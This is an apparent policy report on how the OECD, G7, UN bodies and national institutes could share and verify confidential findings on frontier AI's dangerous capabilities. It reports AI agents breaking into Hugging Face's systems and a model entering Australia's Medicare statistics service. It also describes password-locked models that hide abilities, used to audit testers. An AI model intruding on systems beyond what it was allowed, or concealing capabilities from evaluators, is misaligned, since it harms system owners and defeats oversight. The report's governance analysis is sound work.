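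A body can send its testers to the developer's premises instead of transferring the finding. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests that international auditors could eventually run evaluations at data centres, but only after pilot projects had found ways to do this without accidentally spreading information. The weights would stay with the developer, but the testers would remember what they saw and the developer might copy their tasks. Members would have to trust the testers, who would have to trust the developer not to give them a weaker version of the model. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights, could show whether the model tested was the one later released, provided the developer let the testers compute it both times.

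Another possibility is to give the full record to any government that can show it will prevent leaks. International assessors would check the government's computer security, staff vetting and secrecy laws, as they do for countries that want to receive tax data from abroad. If 60 governments passed and each reduced its risk to 0.1%, the chance of a leak would be 6%, the same as for the 60-person secretariat. But all 60 governments could use what they read. Assessors can detect carelessness much more easily than bad intentions, so China would probably pass while a small country with a vulnerable grid might fail. Members would also have to trust the assessors not to fail a country for political reasons.

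The most ambitious design is a computation that reveals only its result. The developer would supply encrypted weights and the tester encrypted tasks. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip, would run the model on the tasks and release only the score. A zero-knowledge proof would go further by showing mathematically that the computer had run the agreed test, without revealing the weights or tasks. For a frontier model, producing such a proof would take far more computing power than the test itself.

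Belfield describes a simpler check in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with a training run the company has not declared. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about what it is computing.

A dangerous-capability evaluation is much harder to seal, because testers adjust their methods as they go and have to read the transcripts. Sealed computation is better suited to repeating a test than to developing one. A national institute could develop the test with ordinary access, and an international body could then confirm the score by rerunning the test in an enclave. The enclave would reveal only the score, unless a flaw in the chip exposed more. Members would have to trust the people who wrote the grading software and the company that made the chip. That company would probably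 be American, which China might not accept.

### The fairness objection

Each of these designs leaves some governments with a conclusion they cannot fully check. They may refuse to act on it, and there is good precedent for refusing. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented intelligence on Iraq's weapons to the Security Council. His central claims were that Iraq had stocks of chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Both turned out to be wrong, and the governments that had asked for more time and better evidence were right to ask.

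Countries that supply AI findings would also have their own interests. A finding that open-weight models had become too dangerous would help American companies that sell closed ones, while much of the harm would fall on poorer countries that relied on free models. Even an accurate finding could mislead if the supplier had withheld an equally worrying result about a closed model. Outsiders would be unable to see that omission. Carnegie and Carson warn that confidentiality gives informed governments this kind of power, because they can decide whom an organisation scrutinises by choosing what to tell it.

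The objection is also one of principle. Rost draws two requirements from political philosophy. Those who must obey a decision should receive reasons they can assess, and those subject to power should have a practical way to challenge how it is used. Rost rates the IAEA "adequate" on the first but "strained" on the second, partly because the five permanent members of the Security Council have nuclear weapons while denying them to others. These ratings are Rost's own judgment, but an AI body would probably do worse on both, since few governments could judge a cyber evaluation even if they could read it. According to Xinhua, Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the Security Council in September 2026 that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", including between a few countries and the rest of the world.

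How much this should count depends on what the body asks its members to do. A government loses little by passing a warning on to its electricity companies, so it can reasonably accept one on trust. But if the body asks a government to ban a model that its hospitals use, the government is entitled to much better evidence. If the body cannot show that evidence, it should limit itself to warnings and advice.

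It could also let governments check its findings through people they choose. If each of the UN's five regional groups picked two experts to read the full record, the ten extra readers would add about one percentage point to the risk in the illustration. The experts could publish their disagreements without describing the attack. Carnegie and Carson suggest that an organisation earns trust by showing that it rejects faulty information. An AI body could also build a reputation by publishing tests of open-weight models, which anyone can repeat.

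These measures would not satisfy a government that distrusted its region's experts. But that government would have even less say over a club, which can appoint its testers without asking outsiders. The fairness objection supports giving members more ways to check findings rather than excluding most governments.

Giving members more detail can also lead suppliers to provide less. In 2012, ICAO's members disagreed about how much of each other's audit results they should see. Some wanted to see more so that they could offer better-targeted help, while others worried about national security or about competitors using the results against their airlines. ICAO observed that exposing poor performance made states work harder to correct it, but warned that wider disclosure might lead states to cooperate less with its auditors unless there was a promise not to punish anyone over the results.

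### Impossible or refused

The only strictly impossible arrangement is one that gives every member the full record while keeping it from the supplier's rivals, when those rivals are also members. The others are possible in principle, though some need technology that is not yet ready, and ICAO already runs versions of two of them. Whether an AI body could do the same depends mainly on the governments and companies that hold the models.

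States might have good reasons to refuse. It would be ordinary caution for the United States to decline to send attack transcripts to a new agency with untested security. But fear of leaks would not explain a US refusal if the agency asked only for a paragraph of advice to grid operators, after the model's launch and with the developer's consent. The same test applies to China, which could call for equal participation at the UN and still refuse to report anything about its own models. Such refusals would not be limited to universal bodies. The White House's reported request in September 2026 that developers hold back new models was aimed at Britain, a close ally.

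The US has also agreed to a channel for AI incident alerts with China, the rival whose membership is supposed to make a universal body unsafe. The US may prefer this channel to a universal body because it controls each message and can expect something in return, but the agreement shows that it can accept telling China about some AI dangers. At the Security Council, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for broader sharing, through secure channels that would let governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts exchange information about emerging threats, according to Xinhua. Arms control offers some support for taking the risk. Acton's *International Verification and Intelligence* (2014) acknowledges that sharing intelligence endangers both the agencies that supply it and the inspectors who receive it, but concludes that effective verification depends on this sharing.

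A refusal can also be reversed. Carnegie and Carson find that governments and international officials usually prefer to leave confidentiality rules as they are, and that reform often becomes possible only after a political shock, such as the end of the Cold War. Governments that want an AI body to receive sensitive findings could draft its confidentiality rules early, as the OPCW's founders did before it had any inspectors.

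## What the OECD and the G7 receive from developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft already report to the OECD on how they manage the risks of their models, under a voluntary scheme that the G7 started. The OECD publishes everything they send and does not accept confidential information.

The scheme grew out of the G7's 2023 summit in Hiroshima. By that December, the G7 had adopted a code of conduct with 11 actions for companies that build advanced AI, including reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping users recognise AI-generated content. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to monitor how companies applied the code. The OECD launched a questionnaire in February 2025, 21 months after the summit, as Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) recount in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*.

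### The questionnaire and who answers it

The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had seven sections and 39 questions, several of which touch on dangerous capabilities. A company describes how it tests whether a model is ready to leave development, when it tests in secure environments, how it limits access to unreleased weights, and how it tells governments and others about the outcome of risk evaluations. But these questions concern the company's general practice, so a developer could answer all 39 truthfully without mentioning a specific test result, such as its newest model breaking into a simulated power grid.

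Organisations that develop or deploy advanced AI can report if they are based in an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group within the OECD) or another country that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China belongs to none of these groups, so the Chinese developers Zhipu and Moonshot presumably cannot take part.

On 30 November 2026 the OECD's public list contained 60 reports from about 44 organisations. Of these reports, 25 dated from 2025 and 35 from October and November 2026. None came from China. Among the larger model developers, participation was uneven:

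| Developer | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably (one American entry has no name) |
| Amazon | Yes | Pledged, but not listed |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | Pledged, but not listed |
| Meta, xAI | No | No |

The pledges date from May 2026, when the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire. The new version has separate tracks for model developers, application developers and companies that only use AI, covers newer systems such as agents, and is easier for small firms to complete. The organisations that reported in 2026 therefore include the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea, neither of which is likely to know much about unreleased frontier models. No French organisation had reported in 2025, but ten of the 35 reports in 2026 came from France, which held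 the G7 presidency that year.

### What the answers contained

Bogen and colleagues read the first 24 reports, which ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Companies described their testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. Most did not clearly distinguish current practices from planned ones. Some large developers, which had the most to report, gave less detail than smaller firms and referred readers to documents they had already published.

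Most of the answers in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) direct readers to sections of the company's website. The report also mentions an agreement Anthropic had signed with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. The companies had therefore set up a private channel for some of the information that would be most useful to governments and is least likely to appear in the OECD's public reports.

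The OECD's own analysis, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, was more favourable. It found that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Several participants also said that preparing a report had helped their technical, legal and executive teams work together. They strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, arguing that it could penalise honesty. The concern is reasonable, because a company that admitted a weakness might rank below one that concealed it. But even without a ranking, a company can conceal a weakness with little risk if nobody checks its answers.

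### Confidentiality and verification

Under the terms on its website in November 2026, the OECD publishes companies' responses in full without reviewing or redacting them, and companies must leave out confidential, proprietary or otherwise sensitive information. The OECD does not verify the responses, and a listing does not certify that a company follows the code.

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* set out slightly more demanding rules in June 2026. OECD staff checked that a company was eligible, had answered every question and had supplied working links. The OECD could also request non-public supporting information, and could remove a company whose report was inaccurate or more than a year old. The power to request non-public information is the closest the scheme has come to a confidential channel, but no public record shows the OECD using it, and it is not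 in the November terms. Amazon's only report was still on the list at the end of November, when it was 13 months old.

Developers' annual reports could include a confidential part. Bogen and colleagues suggest layered reports, with accessible summaries for most readers and technical annexes for experts. Participants in a Brookings discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues proposed separating what developers should tell the public from what they should tell evaluators. If the reports had a confidential part, the OECD would need staff who could judge a cyber evaluation, and developers would need a reason to send one. An annual report would also arrive too late to carry most warnings about unreleased models.

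### Incident monitoring

The OECD also tracks harm that has already occurred. Since late 2023 it has run a public monitor in which software searches news articles for events involving AI and groups reports of the same event. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as injury or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to an incident.

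The power-grid finding would arguably count as a hazard, but the monitor would not include it until the press reported it. The same was true of the OpenAI model that got into Australia's Medicare statistics service in June 2026. The monitor is useful for studying which harms are becoming common, although its coverage is better for events that journalists notice.

In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents. Its 29 items, seven of them mandatory, cover matters such as what happened, how serious the harm was and which AI system was involved. The framework neither requires anyone to report nor provides a secure way to do so, but two governments that used it would at least describe an event in the same terms. The US and China could use it for their incident channel.

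Legal duties to report incidents come from laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI, not from the OECD or the G7. Participants in the Brookings discussion warned that different methods could make reports from different jurisdictions hard to compare. They also noted that California and New York had coordinated their definitions of an incident.

The OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, has suggested a more active role. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), he told a session in New Delhi in February 2026 that coordinated transparency and incident reporting were the most critical infrastructure to build for frontier safety, and that the common framework could evolve into an international AI incident response centre. Such a centre would be much more useful in an emergency than a database of news stories,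 but the session left open what legal authority it would have and who would govern it.

### What the leaders agreed at Évian

The G7 leaders had a chance to ask developers for more on 17 June 2026, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined them for lunch at Évian. The US government had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models five days earlier. That decision "loomed large" in the discussion, according to Euronews (2026), because US allies realised they could lose access to the best American technology at any moment.

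Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international forum that would set accepted testing standards and provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies, according to Ya Libnan's *New global order* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story. Hassabis's proposal would probably be easier for the US government to accept, but it would give other members little protection if the US again decided to cut them off.

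Exame's *No G7, Amodei e Hassabis pedem coalizão liderada pelos EUA* (2026) reports that the two-hour lunch produced no formal commitment. The leaders adopted nine declarations at the summit, none of them mainly about frontier AI. However, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) quotes the two relevant passages in the summit texts. In one, the leaders supported data sharing, "impartial evaluations" and common methods for assessing AI models. In the other, they asked the G7's cyber expert group to improve information sharing "as appropriate" in light of recent frontier models. That group consists mainly of finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators, so it is much better placed to warn banks than electricity companies.

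President Macron went further at his closing press conference, saying that the participants had agreed to build a platform on which democracies would set common standards and share information about security risks and solutions (*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, 2026). Ministers were to finalise the work in September. He did not say who would run the platform or whether developers would have to give it anything.

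The closest public match so far is the Paris declaration of 9 November, but three G7 countries, Germany, Italy and the United States, were not among its first signatories. It has not given the G7 a testing body or a confidential channel.

### Agreement without an institution

The G7 can agree on a text quickly because it has few members and no formal procedure. *The G7 Evian Summit's Significant Performance So Far* (Kirton, 2026) reports that the leaders, including President Trump, approved six statements containing 112 commitments on the first day at Évian. Officials had negotiated for months beforehand, but no parliament had to ratify the results. If seven governments needed to make the same request to a developer after a dangerous finding, their leaders could agree to it in a phone call.

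G7 governments could also share the evidence through existing intelligence ties. The US, the UK and Canada belong to the Five Eyes. These three, along with France, Germany and Italy, are NATO allies with common rules for classified material, and Japan has separate security agreements with most of them. A classified report on the power-grid test could therefore reach several G7 governments without a new treaty. But the members' intelligence and defence agencies would have to pass it on, since the G7 itself has no secure archive or cleared staff. It also has no laboratory to check the report.

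Continuity is another weakness. The "G7 Secretariat" that Macron thanked at Évian was the French government's organising team for the year. The presidency passes to another member each January, and the new host sets the agenda. The Hiroshima scheme continued as the presidency moved from Japan to Italy, Canada and France, largely because the OECD had permanent staff to run it. A French platform without similar institutional support would depend more on the next host.

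The United States will host the G7 next. Its administration, which rejects global governance of AI, could let Macron's platform lapse or replace it with the American-led body that Hassabis proposed. A platform without the US would have trouble getting unreleased American models, and American leadership might bring the developers closer to the G7. The other members would then depend on the US government for both access to the models and the forum's agenda.

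### How governments qualify to receive tax data

The OECD already hosts a body that helps governments exchange confidential information. The Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes has more than 170 members, including the United States, China and many small island states. It oversees a standard under which banks report accounts held by foreign residents to their own tax authority, which passes the details each year to the country where the account holder lives. In 2023 governments exchanged information on more than 130 million accounts this way.

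Before a country can receive the data, specialists from other members' tax authorities assess how well it would protect that data. They check whether its laws keep the data secret and restrict their use, mainly to tax purposes. They also check how its tax authority vets staff, controls access to computers and records who opens which files, and whether the country can investigate breaches and punish those responsible. A country that fails may still have to send data to others but receives none until it has fixed the problems. The Global Forum helps poorer members fix them.

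Confidentiality requirements have excluded even close partners from receiving data. When Switzerland began exchanging account data in 2018, it sent none to Cyprus or Romania, both EU members, because they did not yet meet the requirements.

A country that passes the assessment exchanges data only with governments that it has listed as partners and that have listed it in return. A government can also suspend exchanges later. Switzerland did so with Russia in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, although Russia remained a member of the Global Forum. An AI body with a similar rule could admit China without obliging the United States to share anything with China. But membership would be worth little to a country that most suppliers of findings excluded.

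The best-known breach occurred in Bulgaria, which had already qualified to receive data. In 2019 a hacker stole tax agency records on about five million people, in a country of seven million. The stolen files included account information from other governments. Foreign partners suspended deliveries while Bulgaria improved its security. Passing an assessment therefore doesn't guarantee that a country will keep data safe, though the prospect of losing future data gives it a strong reason to fix its systems. There may have been other breaches that the public doesn't know about, because governments must report breaches to the exchange system's secretariat, which tells the other participants but doesn't have to tell the public.

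The tax system is easier to run than one for AI findings would be. Account data mostly concern the recipient's own residents, who can complain to their government if it leaks the data, whereas leaked attack code could harm people in countries that never received it. Tax authorities also have data to offer one another, but few governments have findings on unreleased models to exchange. The law requires banks to supply the information in a standard format, while outside the EU most developers can still choose whether to let a government test their models. Even so, the US has not joined the common standard for tax data. It belongs to the Global Forum but relies on its own law, under which it generally receives more information than it sends.

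An AI body could require a similar assessment before sharing technical summaries. Such assessments detect carelessness better than bad intentions, so the body would need a much stronger reason to send anyone the attack code. It should not require an assessment for warnings, because a country that failed could miss a warning about its own power grid, whereas failing the tax assessment may mean lost revenue.

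## Proposals to give the United Nations its own testing capacity

The United Nations could employ its own testers if member states paid for them and developers gave them access to models. For now it has the UN Panel, whose 40 experts assess tests that others have run. The UN secretary-general and a group of governments want a stronger international role, but their proposals do not specify who would test which models.

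### How the UN Panel works

The Panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research on AI outside the military domain. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that its members prepared their preliminary first report in three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The Panel released that report in July and promised a first comprehensive report in 2027.

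The preliminary report names 21 people in the Panel's secretariat, including its coordinator, Amandeep Singh Gill. Nine are rapporteurs from UN bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union and the human rights office. Three help with editing and drafting, and the rest handle coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications. None of these jobs involves testing models. The staff who help with drafting are accountable to the Panel for content, and the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

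Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropy, gave money or help in kind. The secretariat says the Panel could not have done its work without them, but does not state the amounts. Voluntary funding is a weak basis for a testing body, since a donor could stop paying after an unwelcome result.

The General Assembly allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, and members must disclose conflicts of interest. China, Germany and the United States have two each. All 40 members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other outside source. UN rules for such experts also forbid them to use what they learn for private gain or to reveal unpublished information.

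These rules would matter more if the Panel handled confidential findings, because several members come from industry. For example, Joëlle Barral has directed research at Google DeepMind, and Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud. A testing body would have to keep people with such ties from seeing findings about their own companies or competitors.

McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, doubts the Panel's independence on other grounds, arguing that the claim of independence needs more evidence and that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is a political choice. The same is true of any body that chooses which dangers to study, but it doesn't show that anyone has told the members what to write.

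### The evidence behind its reports

The July report has 386 references, including academic papers, company blogs and news stories. Its account of dangerous cyber capabilities relies on results that developers and software makers had already published. For example, Firefox engineers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of advanced models, up from about 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The report calls this a 1,000% increase, although its own figures imply at least 1,300%. The error does not change the conclusion, but it suggests that the Panel was working quickly.

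Maria Ressa, who chairs the Panel with Yoshua Bengio, said that the Panel required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This requirement makes the report harder for a sceptical government to dismiss. But it would work poorly for warnings, because the first evidence that a model could attack a power grid would probably come from a single test that few scientists had seen.

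The first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in September 2026, examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to the Panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the evidence came from the two companies' disclosures, wider research and an investigation by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Legit.ng's *As AI agents evolve, UN panel calls for stronger safety measures* reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The Panel had to rely on others to select and interpret that material.

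Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) dispute that reading in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They object that the brief attributes motives to the agents based on text they generated, for instance when it describes some as willingly making a "sacrifice" for the group. They also think the Panel should have paid more attention to OpenAI's responsibility for poor security. With access to the full logs, UN staff could at least have checked how typical the quoted messages were, but more testing would not settle how much blame OpenAI deserves.

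The Panel is not publicly known to have tested a model or received a developer's unpublished results. Its mandate might allow it to read such results, since they are also existing research. But it could hardly base a public report on evidence that readers cannot see.

The brief also argues persuasively that evidence should be collected internationally, because no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. A UN body could collect this evidence without a laboratory if governments and companies sent it their incident reports.

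The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and calls the institutions for independent assessment "embryonic". It also states that most governments in advanced economies lack the necessary technical staff, citing a 2024 academic article. The article predates much of UK AISI's growth, but the small teams in most of the Network suggest that the statement is still true.

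The Panel suggests building national and regional safety institutes and lending technical experts to regulators. It expects access to the most powerful models to remain restricted for national security reasons. It calls a UN platform for continuous discussion among developers, governments and scientists "one promising option". Such a platform would be a much smaller step than a UN laboratory.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

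The leaders of Finland and Norway went further in September 2026. Their joint call, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks for mandatory testing before release. It also asks UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" a new international institution, which should be able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

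Enabling verification could mean testing models, approving other testers or only agreeing on a method. The institution would also need to know when a model crosses a threshold before it could convene states in response. Developers mostly define these thresholds themselves, and the Panel notes that no outside body verifies them to a common standard. An institution without testers would therefore depend on a developer or national institute to tell it when a model had crossed one.

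The first signatories came from 20 states and the European Commission. The states included Kenya and South Africa, but not India, Japan or any of the Security Council's five permanent members. By the eve of the Barbados summit in November, the number of states had risen to 32, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

Broad support helps to create an institution, but the signatories cannot give it most of what it would need to test models. They could write standards and pay staff, and the Commission could use its legal powers over models on the EU market. The rest would have to come from governments that had not signed. The American and British institutes have the longest record of testing unreleased models, and neither government was on the first list of signatories.

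### What Guterres proposed at Bridgetown

The UN and Barbados held their summit in Bridgetown on 23 November. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* quotes António Guterres asking states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight". But the hosts' joint call at the close of the summit asked states only to "begin discussions" on such a framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026).

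The framework's proposed contents are closer to a testing system. UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules* lists coordinated approaches to testing, minimum transparency, and independent evaluation and oversight of frontier models. Gill said before the summit that the framework would give countries a structure for building their own safety systems, and would not be a treaty or a regulation. Guterres also asked for comparable assessments and common terms, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Common terms would help a government compare British and American findings about the same model, but would not entitle it to either set of findings.

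Guterres also wants a fund to help countries build AI capacity, including the ability to test systems in local conditions. He is seeking about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the closing declaration named no donors and contained no firm financial commitments, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. UK AISI costs roughly $80 million a year, so $3 billion would fund an institute of that size for more than 35 years. Most of the money would presumably go to computing, training and other development needs, but 2% of it a year, or about $60 million, would pay for a substantial testing programme.

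The United States planned to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown and the organisers expected Chinese experts to attend, but Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from either government. Guterres would recommend that his successor pay particular attention to control of AI, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, but the successor will not be bound to do so.

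Two leaders at the summit suggested ways to put pressure on developers. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that her government should buy an AI system only if it could shut the system off. President Macron, in a video message, argued that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris declaration to gain access to markets. By then, 18 heads of state or government supported the declaration. If their countries also required companies to admit UN-approved testers, companies that refused could lose sales there. Companies could still keep their most sensitive models off those markets, as they can with the EU.

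### Designs for an "IAEA for AI"

The idea of an international inspector predates these proposals. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), three leaders of OpenAI, including Sam Altman, proposed an authority that could inspect the most capable AI systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI considered such an agency in its 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity*, but did not recommend creating one yet. It preferred a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a capacity-building network and a fund. The UN has since created the panel and the dialogue, and Guterres is now asking for money for the fund.

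*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, including Bengio, describes several possible institutions, including a scientific commission much like the present Panel, a governance organisation that would set standards and could monitor compliance, and a safety research project modelled on large shared laboratories such as CERN. Ho and colleagues recognised that the research project might draw scarce safety researchers away from the companies building the models, and that these companies might hesitate to give it access to their models.

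Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a less intrusive system in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify that a country regulates its AI companies properly, without inspecting each company itself, much as ICAO audits national aviation authorities. Participating countries would refuse imports that depended on AI from uncertified countries. The organisation would need far fewer people able to run a cyber evaluation, but it would learn only whether a country had a sound testing system, not whether a particular unreleased model could attack a power grid.

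A body that learned about particular models could be a UN laboratory, a small office that commissions work from national institutes, or a group of regional centres. The cost of each can be estimated from UK AISI, which has $80 million and more than 100 technical staff, or no more than $800,000 per technical employee. That figure includes computing, premises, research grants and all other staff. It is crude, but accurate enough to distinguish a $20 million proposal from a $200 million one.

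### A UN laboratory

A laboratory with 60 technical staff would cost up to $48 million a year at the British rate. That is an ordinary sum for an international organisation (the OPCW spends about €80 million a year), but it would be a difficult request at the UN, which cut its regular budget for 2026.

Qualified staff might be harder to find than funding. The UN sets professional salaries by comparison with the best-paid national civil service, in practice the US federal government's. CAISSI, which pays federal salaries, already struggles to match private-sector pay, and a UN laboratory would compete for the same few people. The UN Charter makes competence the main criterion for hiring but also calls for wide geographical recruitment. Recruiting widely would help with testing across languages, but could become an obstacle if governments treated posts in a small cyber team as national entitlements.

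The laboratory would need an agreement with each developer and probably the consent of the developer's home government. An order like the June directive to Anthropic could stop a laboratory with staff from 30 countries, even if it were in New York.

Under a 1946 convention, UN premises and archives are inviolable, so the host country's police could not search a UN testing laboratory for a rival's test results. But the UN's immunity also means that a developer generally could not sue it if the laboratory leaked the developer's secrets. The host agreement would have to address this risk, perhaps through insurance and arbitration, before any company handed over model weights.

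The General Assembly could create the laboratory without the Security Council, so no country would have a veto. In February 2026 it appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. But the US pays a larger share of the UN's regular budget than any other member and could withhold money. More importantly, it could deny the laboratory access to unreleased American models, and China could do the same with Chinese ones.

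The laboratory could begin with open-weight models, which it could test without anyone's permission. Fifteen specialists would cost up to $12 million a year, about as much as CAISSI receives. By publishing its tests, the laboratory could build a reputation before it approached developers.

### Commissioning national institutes

A UN body could instead commission tests from approved national institutes, as the OPCW does with chemical samples. The OPCW regularly tests laboratories on their ability to identify unknown chemicals in samples. It designates those that do well enough, and they can lose the designation if their results get worse. For an investigation, the OPCW sends samples to at least two designated laboratories and compares their findings.

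In an AI version, the organisers could give each institute a model with a hidden ability that only they knew about. Researchers have trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If an institute failed to bring out the ability without the password, the UN body would know not to rely on that institute's reassuring results. The body could repeat the exercise each year with harder models, but would need good specialists to design them.

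A core staff of 25 would cost up to $20 million a year. A commissioned test that took ten specialists one month would cost about $670,000 at the British rate, or $1.3 million if two institutes each ran it separately. Having two institutes test ten models a year would add $13 million, bringing the total to about $33 million. That is cheaper than a full laboratory, mainly because governments have already paid to set up the institutes.

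This approach would also expose developers' secrets to fewer people. An American institute could test an American model under its existing agreement and send the UN body only a conclusion. The institute would still need permission from the developer and from any intelligence agency whose material it had used. Governments could make this easier by agreeing on a standard conclusion in advance or by passing laws that allowed their institutes to report one.

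Finding two independent testers would be the main difficulty. Only the United Kingdom has a comparable record of testing American models before release, and the White House has reportedly interrupted British access once. Beijing might not see a British check on an American result as independent. Washington would be just as suspicious if two Chinese institutes tested a Chinese model and declared it safe. Both sides could first test the same open-weight model and compare results. This would show whether their methods agreed, but not whether either side was hiding something about its own companies.

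A supplying government could also withhold a result. The Trump administration, which reportedly halted the public reports of CAISI, could forbid CAISI to answer the UN. The UN body should therefore publish a list of the models it has asked about and whether it has received an answer for each. This would at least make a refusal visible, without revealing anything about the model.

### Regional centres

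Guterres told the Bridgetown summit that a UN-supported network for AI capacity-building already has 27 centres of excellence in five regions. Some of these could become shared testing centres for countries that can't afford their own. The Caribbean Public Health Agency is a precedent. It provides laboratory services to more than 20 countries and territories, many of them too small to maintain the same expertise alone.

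These centres would be best at finding failures that an institute in London or Washington is likely to miss. The Panel's July report gives an example in Tigrinya, a language spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A centre could test the products that its region's hospitals and banks use, through ordinary commercial accounts or downloaded weights.

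Five centres with 12 technical staff each would cost up to $48 million a year at British rates, and probably less where salaries are lower. The centres could share computing, which delegates at Bridgetown discussed but did not agree to fund. Each centre would need an agreement with its host country covering tax, immunity and the handling of dangerous test material. American chip export rules could limit the hardware some centres could buy, though those centres could rent it elsewhere.

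No single government could easily stop this work, because the centres would not depend on unreleased models. For the same reason, they could do little to warn about a new American model before its release. Donors could also undermine the centres by funding buildings and training courses but not the specialists' salaries.

Regional centres could still make warnings issued elsewhere much more useful. High-income countries have about 500 computer incident response teams, while low-income countries have six, according to Gill. If the UN learned that a model could break into power grids, many poor countries would have nobody ready to tell their electricity companies what to do. A regional centre with a few security specialists could turn the warning into instructions without seeing the attack method.

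| | UN laboratory | Commissioned institutes | Regional centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 60 | 25, plus the institutes' testers | 60 across five centres |
| Rough yearly cost | Up to $48 million | About $33 million for ten models | Up to $48 million |
| Access before release | New agreements with every developer | Whatever the institutes already have | Unlikely |
| Legal needs | UN immunity, liability rules, export licences | Permission to report findings | Host agreements, access to chips |
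| Who could block it | Developers, the US and China, major funders | Governments that hold the findings, and developers | Mainly donors and host governments |

Commissioned testing is the most realistic way for the UN to learn about unreleased models, because governments would have to share only a conclusion, not give foreign testers access to a model. Regional centres would do the most for countries that have no testers. The two proposals would work well together, since regional centres would help people act on the warnings obtained through commissioned testing. A full UN laboratory makes sense only if the United States and China both want one.

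### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China could build an alternative outside the UN. At the main AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to base in the city. Chinese officials said it would promote cooperation on innovation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate rules and technical standards. The announced aims did not include a laboratory or the testing of unreleased models.

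The new organisation could still take on testing. China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, published at the same conference, calls for a system for testing and evaluating AI risks and for sharing information about threats. The plan does not assign these tasks to the organisation, but a body that coordinates technical standards could reasonably start with standards for tests, much as the Network has.

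It could find testers nearby. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners tested Chinese and Western models for risks including cyber attack, biological misuse and persuasion. They concluded that none of the models had crossed their "red lines", the thresholds for intolerable risk, though some had passed lower warning levels. The study shows that people in Shanghai can run broad evaluations of this kind, but its results provide little evidence about present dangers because the newest models have advanced a long way since then.

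The organisation would be more likely than a UN laboratory to see unreleased Chinese models, because the Chinese government could encourage or order its companies to cooperate. But it would be unlikely to see American ones, and the US government would object to sending model secrets to Shanghai. American officials would also ask whether foreign staff there could work independently of the Chinese security services. For the organisation's findings to be credible abroad, China would have to offer strong legal immunities and let it choose its own experts.

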